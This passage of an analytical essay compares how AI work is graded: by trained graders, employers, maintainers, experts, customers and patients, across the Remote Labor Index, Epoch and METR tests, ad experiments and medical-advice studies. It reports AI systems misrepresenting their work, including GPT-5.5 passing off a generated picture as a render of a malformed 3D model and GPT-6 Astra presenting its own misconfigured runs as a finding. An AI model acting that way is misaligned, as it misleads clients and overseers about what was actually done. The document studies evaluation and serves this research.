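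Mazeika and colleagues describe the graders as trained workers and subject experts, while Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page calls them all trained experts. They learned in training to forgive small flaws if the freelancer's work had similar ones, and to look for typical AI faults, such as an image made of pixels when the brief requires a vector drawing that can be enlarged. The grading is not blind, because graders need to know which piece is the freelancer's to use it as the reference. A grader who expects AI work to be poor could therefore be harsher on it.

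Graders spent an average of 11.4 minutes per project, compared with more than an hour per comparison for GDPval. Their instructions were to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. Eleven minutes is plenty of time to notice that a video lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes, but it may not be enough to check an attractive set of architectural drawings.

The researchers asked graders to imagine a reasonable client so that personal preferences would matter less. This is sensible when the real client is unavailable, but it leaves out what only that client knows, such as whether the logo has to fit on a pen. The standard also doesn't account for price. A café owner who would reject a mediocre menu design at $200 might be happy with it at $3, and an AI agent's attempt in the first round of tests cost an average of $2.34 to generate.

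The benchmark leaves out work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The remaining work is much easier for a stranger to grade, but many of the excluded jobs are ones where the client's knowledge would matter most.

### Why the researchers dropped rubrics

Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading each project with its own rubric. They found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design, so they switched to judging the work as a whole.

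One of the projects shows how this can happen. The brief was to replace the emerald-cut stone in an existing engagement ring with a marquise-cut one (a pointed oval), and to deliver a 3D model with realistic images in rose and yellow gold. A rubric might have items for the cut of the stone, the 3D model and the two colours. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 produced a far better ring than earlier models had, but the centre still considered it unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded.

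Someone could add an item about prongs to the rubric, but only after noticing that prongs can go wrong. A jeweller would know this from the start, but a trained worker without experience of jewellery might pass the same ring. Dropping the rubric therefore makes domain expertise more important, because the grader no longer has a specialist's list to work from.

### The faked bathroom

Another project comes with a scanned plan of a property, photographs and measurements. The client wants a floor plan with dimensions, options for the furniture and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. To make such images, a designer normally builds a 3D model of the room and renders it, which means having software calculate what the room would look like.

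GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive image of a bathroom and a 3D model. It had made the image with an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A grader who looked only at the image would have seen competent work. To discover the problem, the grader had to open the 3D model and compare it with the image.

A render should show how a particular room will look at its real dimensions, but a generated picture can show a bathtub that would never fit, and the client might not find out until installation. The client did ask for a realistic picture and got one, which might be enough for choosing a colour scheme. But the picture's polish raised the grade for presentation and also made the picture look like evidence of a model that barely existed.

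The same difficulty defeated an automated judge. The Center for AI Safety built an AI agent that was supposed to open both pieces of work in the proper applications, inspect them as a client would and decide whether to accept the AI's. The researchers set its threshold using four earlier models, so that it passed about as much of their work as human graders had, 3.3% overall. They then applied it to two newer models:

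| Model | Human graders | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the judge's weak computer skills. An agent that can't reliably operate 3D software won't find a fault in a 3D model. The researchers' method of setting the threshold could not have revealed the error, because a judge that passed a random 3.3% of projects would also have had the right total. The judge did rank the AI models in nearly the same order as people had, so it may still be useful for showing which one is ahead.

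### From 2.5% to 15.8%

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. By July 2026, Fable 5 held the record at 15.8%, or about 38 projects. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the 95% confidence interval for the newer figure would be about 12% to 21%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since then, so the best rate may already be higher.

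Better models explain only part of the rise. The first agents tested could spend at most $30 on a project, and in one setup a session ended by default after an hour. In 2026 the researchers allowed up to 24 hours and gave Fable 5 $150 per project. They also added a second AI agent to criticise the work as a demanding client would, and the agent doing the project revised it until the critic approved the work or the money ran out. These changes make the test more like real use of AI, but the higher score doesn't show how much the models alone improved.

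### What 94.4% agreement means

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time about whether AI work passed. Agreement is easy when almost everything fails, so this figure is less impressive than it seems next to GDPval's 71%. Two graders who failed every project without reviewing it would have agreed 100% of the time and matched 97.5% of the final verdicts on the best of the first agents.

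Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose each grader passes 4% of projects at random. Both will pass a project 0.04², or 0.16%, of the time and both will fail it 0.96², or 92.16%, of the time. They will agree about 92.3% of the time by chance, so

κ = (0.944 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) = 0.27

The answer changes a lot with the share of work that graders pass:

| Share of work each grader passes | Agreement by chance | Kappa if they agree 94.4% of the time |
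|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.04 |
| 4% | 92.3% | 0.27 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| 15.8% | 73.4% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.89 |

The 4% is an assumption. The published automation rates of the first six agents averaged about 1.8%, but those rates are based on majority verdicts, and the researchers had also rechecked every pass. Individual graders must have passed more work than that. If two graders disagreed 5.6% of the time, one of them passed the work in each of those cases, so at least 2.8% of individual graders' verdicts were passes.

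Kappa arguably understates the graders' reliability here. About 18% of the AI submissions had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, and graders who both reject an empty file are not agreeing by chance. A more useful figure would be how often a second grader confirms a pass. With a pass rate of 4% and disagreement of 5.6%, both graders pass 1.2% of projects (4% minus half of 5.6%). So when one grader passed a project, another would have agreed only 30% of the time. The graders could be very reliable at recognising bad work but unreliable at recognising acceptable work, which is what the automation rate counts.

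All of this assumes that 94.4% is the agreement between two graders. The paper's account of the evaluation gives no formula, and Scale AI says only that a majority vote of three graders achieved this agreement. With three verdicts on every project, the figure could mean at least three things:

| What the 94.4% could be | Projects with a split vote | Agreement between two graders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs of graders who agree | 8.4% | 94.4% |
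| Share of projects on which all three agree | 5.6% | 96.3% |
| Share of single verdicts that match the majority | 16.8% | 88.8% |

If the agreement figure is the share of projects on which the graders were unanimous, kappa at a 4% pass rate rises to 0.51. If it is the share of verdicts that match the majority, the pass rate must have been at least 5.6%, because every split vote contains at least one pass. Outsiders can't settle the question by regrading, since only 10 of the projects are public. Epoch AI's benchmark catalogue labels its *Remote Labor Index* page "Not enough info".

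The 94.4% therefore isn't comparable to GDPval's 71%, which gives half credit when only one grader calls a tie and comes from comparisons that either side could easily win. The Remote Labor Index has a closer equivalent, because its graders also compared two AI submissions with each other and could call them equal. They gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time and opposite preferences 5.9% of the time. In the remaining 37.2%, presumably, one called a tie and the other did not. With GDPval's half credit, agreement would be 56.9 + 18.6, or 75.5%. The graders of the two benchmarks may therefore be about equally consistent when they make similar comparisons.

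The researchers reviewed every pass for mistakes, but looked for wrongly failed work in only 50 randomly chosen comparisons. They found none, which means that the true rate of such mistakes is probably below 5.8%. But 5.8% is more than twice the best agent's score at the time. If graders had wrongly failed that much of its work, its true automation rate would have been about 8%.

Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement among graders to fall as AI work improved and its faults became harder to find. To counter this, they suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time. A new agreement figure for the projects that Fable 5 passed would be more informative than the original 94.4%.

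### Graders who would have to use the work

Epoch AI has tried having its own staff judge AI work in place of an imagined client. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, gave AI agents three tasks from his job and counted a task as completed only if he would want to use the result (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026).

Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for one of Epoch's economic models. The site worked and looked good, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. Ho could see this because he had the original to compare it with. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article, and Ho gave it two rounds of feedback with about forty comments in total. The result was readable but had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. ChatGPT's Atlas browser copied an article's main text to the newsletter platform Substack but invented the footnotes.

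A grader for the Remote Labor Index might have accepted the article, but Ho had to put his name to it, and some of his complaints were about explanations he didn't like. He also knew how long it would take to fix. That may be the most practical measure of quality for someone who has to use the work, because a draft that takes longer to fix than to replace is of little use, even if parts of it are good.

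A larger test followed in October. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how AI models did on regular Epoch work, judged by the standards for employees. The 11 tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each of six models got a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help.

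Epoch graded the work against rubrics listing what it would expect from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues wrote that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

A score of 65% can mean failure because the criteria are not interchangeable. A report with a clear introduction, tidy code and a wrong conclusion may meet most of them and still be unusable. If a model meets each of ten criteria with a probability of 65%, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 1.3% of the time (0.65¹⁰). At 95% per criterion, it would still miss at least one 40% of the time. Real criteria are not independent, since one misunderstanding can spoil several at once, but the example shows why the average score may rise for a long time with little gain in usable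 work, before the amount of usable work increases sharply.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. A reader of the report could easily have believed it. Someone responsible for the experiment would look at the runs, much as the bathroom's grader had to open the 3D model.

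The graphic design task is harder to interpret. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and produced a chart crammed with information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. Most readers would probably find the designer's chart easier to understand. But the staff also prefer it because it looks like an Epoch chart, and another organisation might want the extra detail. Asking outside readers what the data in each chart mean would help to separate clarity from house style.

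It is unclear from these accounts which employees graded each task or whether the grading was blind. Hiding the models' names would prevent favouritism toward one company, but graders would still know that an AI had done the work unless some employees' work was mixed in. Staff may also have mixed feelings about finding that AI can do their jobs. But they would save time if it could, and they act on their verdicts. For example, Epoch removed a basic chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

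This is good evidence that the standard is attainable, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, AI will always look unready on the ones that remain.

In November Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Judging work by what an employer needs can therefore reveal a difference that standard benchmarks miss, but there were so few tasks that one or two could account for much of the gap.

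Two Claude models reached a contractor's standard in analysing a data centre, but not an employee's. An analysis can be good enough to buy from a freelancer but not good enough from a colleague, who should know what the organisation already believes and how it will use the result. Anyone who refers to a "professional standard" needs to specify which of these they mean. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason to be cautious about replacing the staff with an automated judge.

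Epoch's reviewers had already pointed out that benchmark tasks tend to need less context than office work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) concluded that a high score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI can take over a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained.

### Code that passes the tests

Software seems to need human graders least, because automatic tests can check it. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examines how far such tests can replace a person's verdict. In the SWE-bench benchmark, AI agents fix real problems in open-source software, and a fix counts as successful if it passes the project's tests.

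METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches. Maintainers decide which changes become part of a project, and they have to work with the code afterwards. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those, so METR used 68% as the baseline. For example, if maintainers approved 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 34 / 68, or 50%.

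Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some patches broke other parts of the software or did not solve the problem, and others were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. The tests could detect only failures that someone had anticipated. Maintainers also considered whether a stranger could understand and change the code two years later.

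The comparison isn't entirely fair to AI, because a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments and the agents could not. The agents also dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write code that maintainers prefer. With only four reviewers, one unusually strict reviewer could noticeably affect the result.

Maintainers had already accepted all of these human-written patches once, but they accepted only 68% of them in the study. Projects' standards may have risen, or the reviewers may have been stricter in a study than in everyday work. But people who must use the work clearly disagree with one another, and perhaps with their own earlier judgments. Without the human patches for comparison, METR would have blamed AI for all the rejections.

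### One expert with the final word

Many companies need to know whether their own AI product is good enough, rather than how capable AI is in general. In *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge That Drives Business Results* (2024), Hamel Husain, a consultant who helps companies test AI systems, advises them to find the one person, or occasionally two, whose judgement matters most to the product's success. This might be a psychologist for a mental health assistant or a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts. The expert passes or fails each output and explains why.

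Husain argues that such a person sets a consistent standard and brings out unwritten expectations. Three graders who disagree can produce an average score that none of them believes in, and a committee may spend weeks defining a helpful answer. A pass-or-fail grade also forces a decision, while the difference between a 3 and a 4 on a five-point scale often has no practical meaning. The written explanations help developers fix the product or instruct an automated judge. In a project Husain describes for the software company Honeycomb, an automated judge agreed with the company's expert more than 90% of the time after three rounds of revision.

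The obvious objection is that this measures one organization's taste. If a lawyer dislikes short answers, the automated judge will learn to mark them down, and 90% agreement will only show that it learned the lawyer's preference. Exam markers who learn a chief examiner's standard have the same problem.

Whether this is an error depends on what the grade is for. A law firm that wants memos its senior partner will sign should have the partner grade them, and the partner's preference for long answers is then part of the standard. A researcher who wants to know whether AI writes good legal memos should treat the same preference as bias. The employee standard at Epoch and the maintainers' decisions are strong evidence about what those organisations would use, but weaker evidence about research or programming in general. For that, several organisations would have to grade the same work.

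Even a company that cares only about its own standard should check whether its expert applies it consistently. A month after the expert grades a set of outputs, the company could mix 50 of them into the expert's new work, with the names and dates removed. If the expert reverses 15 of those verdicts, a product change that moves the pass rate by a few points will be hard to detect. This check costs very little and doesn't require a second expert, but it can't show whether customers share the expert's taste.

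## Advertisements and product ideas: customers as graders

A company's experts can define what the company considers good, but an advertisement has to work on people outside the company. If its purpose is to make strangers click or buy, their behaviour comes close to measuring its quality. Researchers can observe that behaviour or, more cheaply, ask people what they would do.

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, did both. They randomly assigned 2,234 Americans to work with another person or with an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each pair spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank's annual report, writing text and choosing images in a shared workspace. The agent could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished ad. All the pairs could use an AI image generator, so the experiment compares AI partners with human partners, not AI-made ads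 with ads made without AI.

### Ratings by people and by an AI judge

The pairs produced 11,024 ads. Another 1,168 people, recruited to represent the US population by gender, age and ethnicity, rated 40 ads each, so the average ad received about four ratings. They spent about 25 seconds on each ad. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the text was clear, relevant and engaging, that the image was appealing, and that they were likely to click. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the agent's model, answered the same questions.

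The table shows how ads by human–AI pairs scored compared with ads by two people:

| Question | Human raters | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Text | +0.32 | +0.13 |
| Image | −0.14 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Likely to click | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.07 |

The AI judge's ratings matched people's only for the text, although Ju and Aral say the judge supported the human ratings. Its baseline score for images was about 6.5 out of 7, compared with 4.8 from people, which left little room for a better image to score higher. It also predicted more clicks for the ads by human–AI pairs, which Ju and Aral acknowledge is unsurprising because a related model had helped to make them.

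### From ratings to clicks

The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X in early 2025. They sampled the ads from ten bands, ranked by how likely raters were to click them. The 1,962 ads in the main analysis were shown 4,932,373 times and received 7,546 clicks. The average click-through rate, the share of showings that led to a click, was 0.14%, and the average cost per click was $7.53.

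Neither measure differed significantly between the two kinds of pair. For clicks, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 6% fewer to 4% more for the human–AI pairs.

Text ratings weakly predicted clicks. An extra point was associated with about 3.5% more clicks, or 145 instead of 140 per 100,000 impressions. Visitors also spent longer reading the report when the ad's text was rated higher, though not when the researchers gave every visit equal weight. Image ratings did not predict clicks. An extra point for the image was associated with a cost per click about 18 cents lower, but not significantly so by the usual standard.

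The raters' stated likelihood of clicking was the least useful measure, adding nothing once the analysis included their ratings of text and image. This is probably because people in a survey have to look at every ad, while people on X can scroll past.

In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) found somewhat stronger links between ratings and ad performance when they analysed only the ads made by human–AI pairs. Ads whose text was rated one standard deviation higher got 7.0% more clicks, and ads whose image was rated one standard deviation higher had a 3.9% lower cost per click. Each ad had about four raters, so noise in the ratings probably makes both links look weaker than they are.

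An ad's click rate depends partly on who sees it, which X's software decides. The researchers adjusted for the money spent on each ad, but that does not remove this bias, and neither would more impressions.

### How many impressions a comparison needs

Suppose a firm wants to know whether an ad with a click rate of 1.1% is really better than one with 1.0%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of impressions needed for each ad is approximately

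*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With *p*₁ = 0.010 and *p*₂ = 0.011,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.00990 + 0.01088) / 0.001² ≈ 163,000

The firm therefore needs about 326,000 impressions in total. At an illustrative price of $10 per thousand, they would cost about $3,300. With only 10,000 impressions per ad, the firm would expect 100 clicks on one and 110 on the other, and the worse ad would get at least as many clicks as the better one about a quarter of the time.

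Lower click rates require much larger samples. At the 0.14% click rate on X, detecting a 10% improvement takes about 1.2 million impressions per ad, so all the impressions in the experiment would have been enough to compare only four ads. The average ad had about 2,500 impressions and four clicks, far too few to rank individual ads, though the researchers could still look for patterns across all of them.

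They also estimate that AI partners raised click rates by about 1% through better text, even though the overall rates did not differ. They multiplied the human–AI pairs' advantage in text quality by the link between text quality and clicks to get this figure. This assumes that better text caused the extra clicks, but the researchers did not assign text quality at random. Testing for a 1% difference directly would take about 112 million impressions per group, more than 20 times as many as in the whole experiment.

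A firm usually cares more about sales than clicks, but sales are rarer. If 1% of impressions lead to a click and 2% of clicks lead to a sale, detecting a 10% rise in sales takes about 8.2 million impressions per ad. This is partly why clicks are a popular grade.

### Asking people whether they would buy

Nobody can buy a product that is still an idea, so researchers ask people whether they would buy it. Girotra, Meincke, Terwiesch and Ulrich did this in a 2023 working paper, *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen*. The figures below come from the fuller version, by Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, and differ slightly from those in the working paper.

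The human ideas came from MBA students, who in 2021 had to propose products costing $50 or less for college students. The researchers drew 200 of these ideas at random and had GPT-4 produce another 200, half of them after it was given six successful ideas from earlier classes. About 20 college-age Americans then judged each idea.

| Source | Ideas | Average purchase intent | Ideas in the top 40 |
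|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 200 | 40.4% | 5 |
| GPT-4, same instructions as students | 100 | 46.4% | 15 |
| GPT-4, with six examples | 100 | 49.3% | 20 |

The top 40 ideas matter most here because a firm can discard the bad ones. GPT-4 supplied 35 of the top 40, and the students supplied five.

The percentages are average ratings of purchase intent, which are useful for ranking ideas but don't forecast the share of students who will buy. Respondents chose one of five answers, from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase", which the researchers converted to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. If, of 20 people, two definitely would not buy, six probably would not, six might, five probably would and one definitely would, the average is 46%, although only one person would definitely buy.

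An average score can also hide the product that would sell best. If all 20 people say they might buy a desk lamp, it scores 50%. If eight say they would definitely buy a folding bicycle lock and 12 say they definitely would not, it scores only 40% but might sell better. Customers can disagree because they want different things, whereas when translators disagree about accuracy, at least one of them is probably wrong.

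The researchers also tested whether GPT-4's ideas scored higher because of how they were written. GPT-4 rewrote the students' ideas in its own style, making them about 30% longer, and a new panel rated both versions. Rewriting raised purchase intent by only 0.9 percentage points (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.3), so style probably explains little of GPT-4's lead. The small effect is somewhat surprising, because Kornish and Jones (2021) found in *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End* that people rate ideas higher when the descriptions are longer. However, the MBA students had practised pitching, and GPT-4 might have helped less articulate people more.

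The ratings of the original and rewritten versions correlated at only 0.53, so another panel reading slightly different descriptions would have chosen a rather different top 40.

### The gap between intention and purchase

The main evidence that purchase intent is worth measuring comes from Laura Kornish and Karl Ulrich, who also worked on the GPT-4 study. They examined household products from Quirky, a company that developed ideas submitted by the public. Separate panels of consumers and product development experts rated the original ideas behind 160 products (American Marketing Association, *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter*, 2017). Neither panel knew the products, and the researchers could compare the ratings with sales.

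*The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation* found that consumers identified good ideas better than experts did, and that panels of as few as 20 consumers gave reliable predictions. But consumers' ratings of an idea predicted their intention to buy the finished product better than that intention predicted sales. Price, advertising and competitors also affect sales. In addition, the study used products that Quirky had already chosen for development, and leaving out the worst ideas tends to make any link with sales look weaker.

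Nobody has reported sales for the students' or GPT-4's ideas. The result is good evidence that young Americans found GPT-4's ideas more attractive, but it does not show how much more money a firm would make from them. Customers also can't tell from a paragraph whether a product would be safe or could be made for less than $50. A product engineer would judge both better.

Someone who judges ideas one at a time also can't tell whether the whole set is repetitive. Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4's ideas were more alike than the students'. The human–AI pairs' ads were also more alike. A firm planning a range of ten products would care about this similarity even if each idea scored well.

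### Professionals' forecasts

If marketing professionals could predict customers' behaviour, firms could avoid some of these expensive tests. No careful published study seems to compare professionals' forecasts with measured results for AI-made ads. The closest good evidence comes from *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), in which 15 experts tried to predict the results of 50 real A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company shows randomly chosen visitors different versions of something, such as a web page, and compares what they do.

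The experts were right 48.5% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the majority's choice was right in 24 of the 50 tests. The experts agreed with one another fairly well (average kappa 0.53), so their 15 opinions carried about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. They seem to have shared mistaken ideas about what works.

With only 50 tests, the study could have missed a little skill among the experts. The confidence interval for their agreement with the real results (kappa) runs from −0.24 to 0.17. But the same paper cites a survey by Ron Kohavi in which more than 200 people who work with such tests tried to predict eight results. They got 2.3 right on average, and nobody got the six needed to win a prize.

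MediaPost's trade report *AI Taste Test* is more directly about AI-made advertising. It describes marketers failing to pick the most successful version of a Black Friday message. That version, written by AI, had a click rate of 13%, compared with 7% for the one written by a person. The data come from Persado, which sells AI-written marketing and is unlikely to publicise tests in which its own messages did worse.

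Professional forecasts are sometimes useful, since Berg's circus creators could forecast how an audience would respond to other people's acts. But a circus act may differ from its rivals in obvious ways, while two versions of a web page may differ only in a headline or a button.

### What a click leaves out

The case for having customers grade the work is strongest when the response a firm measures is the one it wants. Customers need no training to know what attracts them, and they have no professional stake in whether AI did the work. Their behaviour can also show that experts are wrong, even when those experts confidently agree.

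A firm can, however, get more clicks by being less honest. In a study reported by NYU Stern, ads made entirely by AI had click rates up to 19% higher than ads by human experts. In the same research, labelling an ad as AI-generated cut clicks by 31%, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. If both effects applied to one ad, the label would turn a 19% advantage into an 18% deficit (1.19 × 0.69 = 0.82). A firm that graded ads only by clicks would conclude that it should leave the label off.

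Customers also react to whether they think an ad was made with AI. Researchers from the Technical University of Munich, Columbia and Harvard analysed more than 16 billion impressions and found that AI-made ads did best when people took them for human work. According to EMARKETER's *AI ads that feel human drive stronger engagement*, the overall click rates were 0.76% for AI-made ads and 0.65% for human-made ones, with no loss in the quality of the resulting conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants). But Peruta (2026) reported in *Research*, an article in *Harvard Business Review*, that AI-made ads did worse in a study of 3,000 US consumers, even when people couldn't tell them from human-made ones. The ads and methods differed, so a result from one group of customers may not hold for another.

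Even honest clicks may come from the wrong people. The think tank in the experiment on X might prefer 50 readers who write laws to 5,000 who close the report after a few seconds. A headline promising a scandal could double the report's click rate but damage the think tank's reputation with those 50. Viewers also can't check most factual claims in an ad, which often concern credence qualities, so a false health claim may attract more clicks than a true one.

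One solution is to let the firm reject ads before customers choose among the rest. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* describes a campaign for an outdoor-activities company in which marketers generated background images with AI, vetted them against the brand's standards and then tested them on Instagram. The AI images had an average click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's. A comparison with one designer is weak evidence about designers in general, but the procedure used both graders well, because the marketers judged which images were acceptable for the brand and the customers' clicks showed which ones caught their attention.

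## Medical advice: patients and physicians

A patient can be delighted with a consultation and still leave with the wrong diagnosis. Medical advice is a standard example of a credence good, whose quality is difficult for the buyer to judge even after receiving it, so it is a hard test of how much the recipient of a service can grade.

### Two groups rate the same consultations

Google built an AI system called AMIE that interviews patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025) compared it with 20 primary care doctors. Twenty actors in Canada and India played 159 scripted patients. Each scripted patient had one chat with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and for up to 20 minutes. The researchers did not tell the actors which was which. The actors filled in a questionnaire straight afterwards,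 and three specialists in the relevant field then graded both consultations blind.

| | Patient-actors | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by one group only | Politeness, listening, explaining the condition, honesty, whether they would see this doctor again | History-taking, accuracy, diagnosis, treatment plan, invented statements |
| Rated by both | Response to concerns, checks of understanding, empathy, patient's welfare | The same four |
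| Information available | Their script and the conversation | The transcript, the diagnoses and plan, the correct diagnosis, notes on ideal care |
| AMIE significantly better | 25 of 26 qualities | 30 of 32 qualities |

The actors' ratings of AMIE and the doctors did not differ significantly for acknowledging mistakes, a question that applied to only 46 cases. The specialists' ratings did not differ significantly on whether the advice to seek more urgent or in-person care was appropriate, or on whether the consultation contained invented statements.

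The patient actors and the specialists both preferred AMIE, but this is weak evidence that patients can grade medical advice. AMIE did better on almost everything, so an actor who noticed only its warmth would still have chosen correctly. Both groups also knew more than patients and reviewing physicians normally would. Tu and colleagues describe the actors as lay participants, but the actors were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners. The specialists had an answer key, which most physicians reviewing a colleague's work do not have.

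In a further analysis, AMIE made diagnoses from the doctors' conversations as well as from its own. An automated evaluator found the two sets about equally accurate, and both more accurate than the doctors' diagnoses. The doctors had therefore asked good enough questions, but AMIE was better at interpreting the answers. This suggests that patients can't see where AMIE did better, because they take part in the questioning but see little of the interpretation.

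The typed chat may also have put the doctors at a disadvantage. AMIE's replies were longer and better structured, which could suggest that more time had gone into them. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, that the difference in style limited the blinding.

In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), patient-actors rated a newer version of AMIE and doctors, both consulting by video. On a scale from 0 to 1, AMIE scored 0.89 for politeness and the doctors 0.88, and both scored 0.87 for listening. But for assessing the actors' condition, AMIE scored 0.91 and the doctors 0.81, a difference that was only just significant. AMIE's lead in manners seems to depend on the medium, though the comparison with the first trial is loose because the AI system had changed. A real patient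 would also find the assessment of their condition much harder to judge than politeness.

Real patients have now rated AMIE too. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) covered 98 cases at a primary care clinic. On the questions both groups answered, clinicians tended to rate AMIE higher than patients did, so patients are not always the more lenient graders. The patients in this study were most often neutral about whether AMIE was honest and would keep their information confidential, which is sensible because one conversation provides little evidence of either.

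### Lay trust in weaker answers

To find out whether laypeople can judge correctness, researchers need answers that read well but are medically weak. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, produced some with GPT-3, a model that is now very old. (The journal *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.)

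Researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer each one. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, giving 3 points for yes, 2 for maybe and 1 for no. A total of 10 or more counted as high accuracy, and anything lower as low accuracy. They then selected 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 doctors' answers. In the main experiment, 96 laypeople each rated ten answers without knowing who or what had written them.

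| Lay rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Easy to understand (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Laypeople rated the high-accuracy AI answers slightly above the low-accuracy ones on every question in the table, but none of the differences was significant. They may have had a little ability to tell the two apart, but far too little to serve as a safety check. They rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers as invalid, so a check that relied on them would have let through the other 87%.

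In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, which is about chance. Their confidence averaged about 3.9 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong.

The title's claim that people "over trust" AI answers goes further than the evidence, because an answer could count as low accuracy even if no physician had called it inaccurate. For example, an answer that received one yes and three maybes would score 9, which counted as low accuracy. "Maybe" meant that the information was debatable or depended on the situation, so laypeople may have been right to accept some of these answers.

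The physicians who set the standard also knew that an AI had written the answers. Three of them later graded doctors' answers too, again knowing the source, and rated the AI's answers significantly less accurate. Six other physicians who did not know the sources found no significant difference. Because the two groups were different people, knowing the source may not explain the whole gap. But Shekar and colleagues sorted the answers using grades from the group that was harsher on AI. Expert grades used as an answer key need to be blind, just as other grades do.

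The doctors' answers were not a strong comparison either. Some were hurried forum replies with spelling mistakes, and participants found them harder to understand. Length does not explain the difference, since all three kinds of answer averaged 40 to 47 words.

The participants were only imagining they were patients. A real patient might notice that an answer recommends a drug they are allergic to, but a physician grading the same text could not know about the allergy.

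### What dietitians and lay users ask for

Another way to compare experts and laypeople is to ask what they would put in a rubric. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, interviewed five dietitians and five people who had previously received nutrition advice. Each person read three requests for advice, about a breakfast cereal, Crohn's disease and weight loss, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then saw three AI answers to each request and could revise their criteria or add new ones. The researchers also ran the study with maths teachers and former pupils.

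For the cereal, one dietitian wanted less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. For weight loss, a dietitian ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, while a lay user asked for examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar. The lay user's criterion would help someone shop, but an answer could meet it and still recommend a diet the dietitian ruled out.

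| Criteria per person | Dietitians, before seeing answers | Dietitians, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
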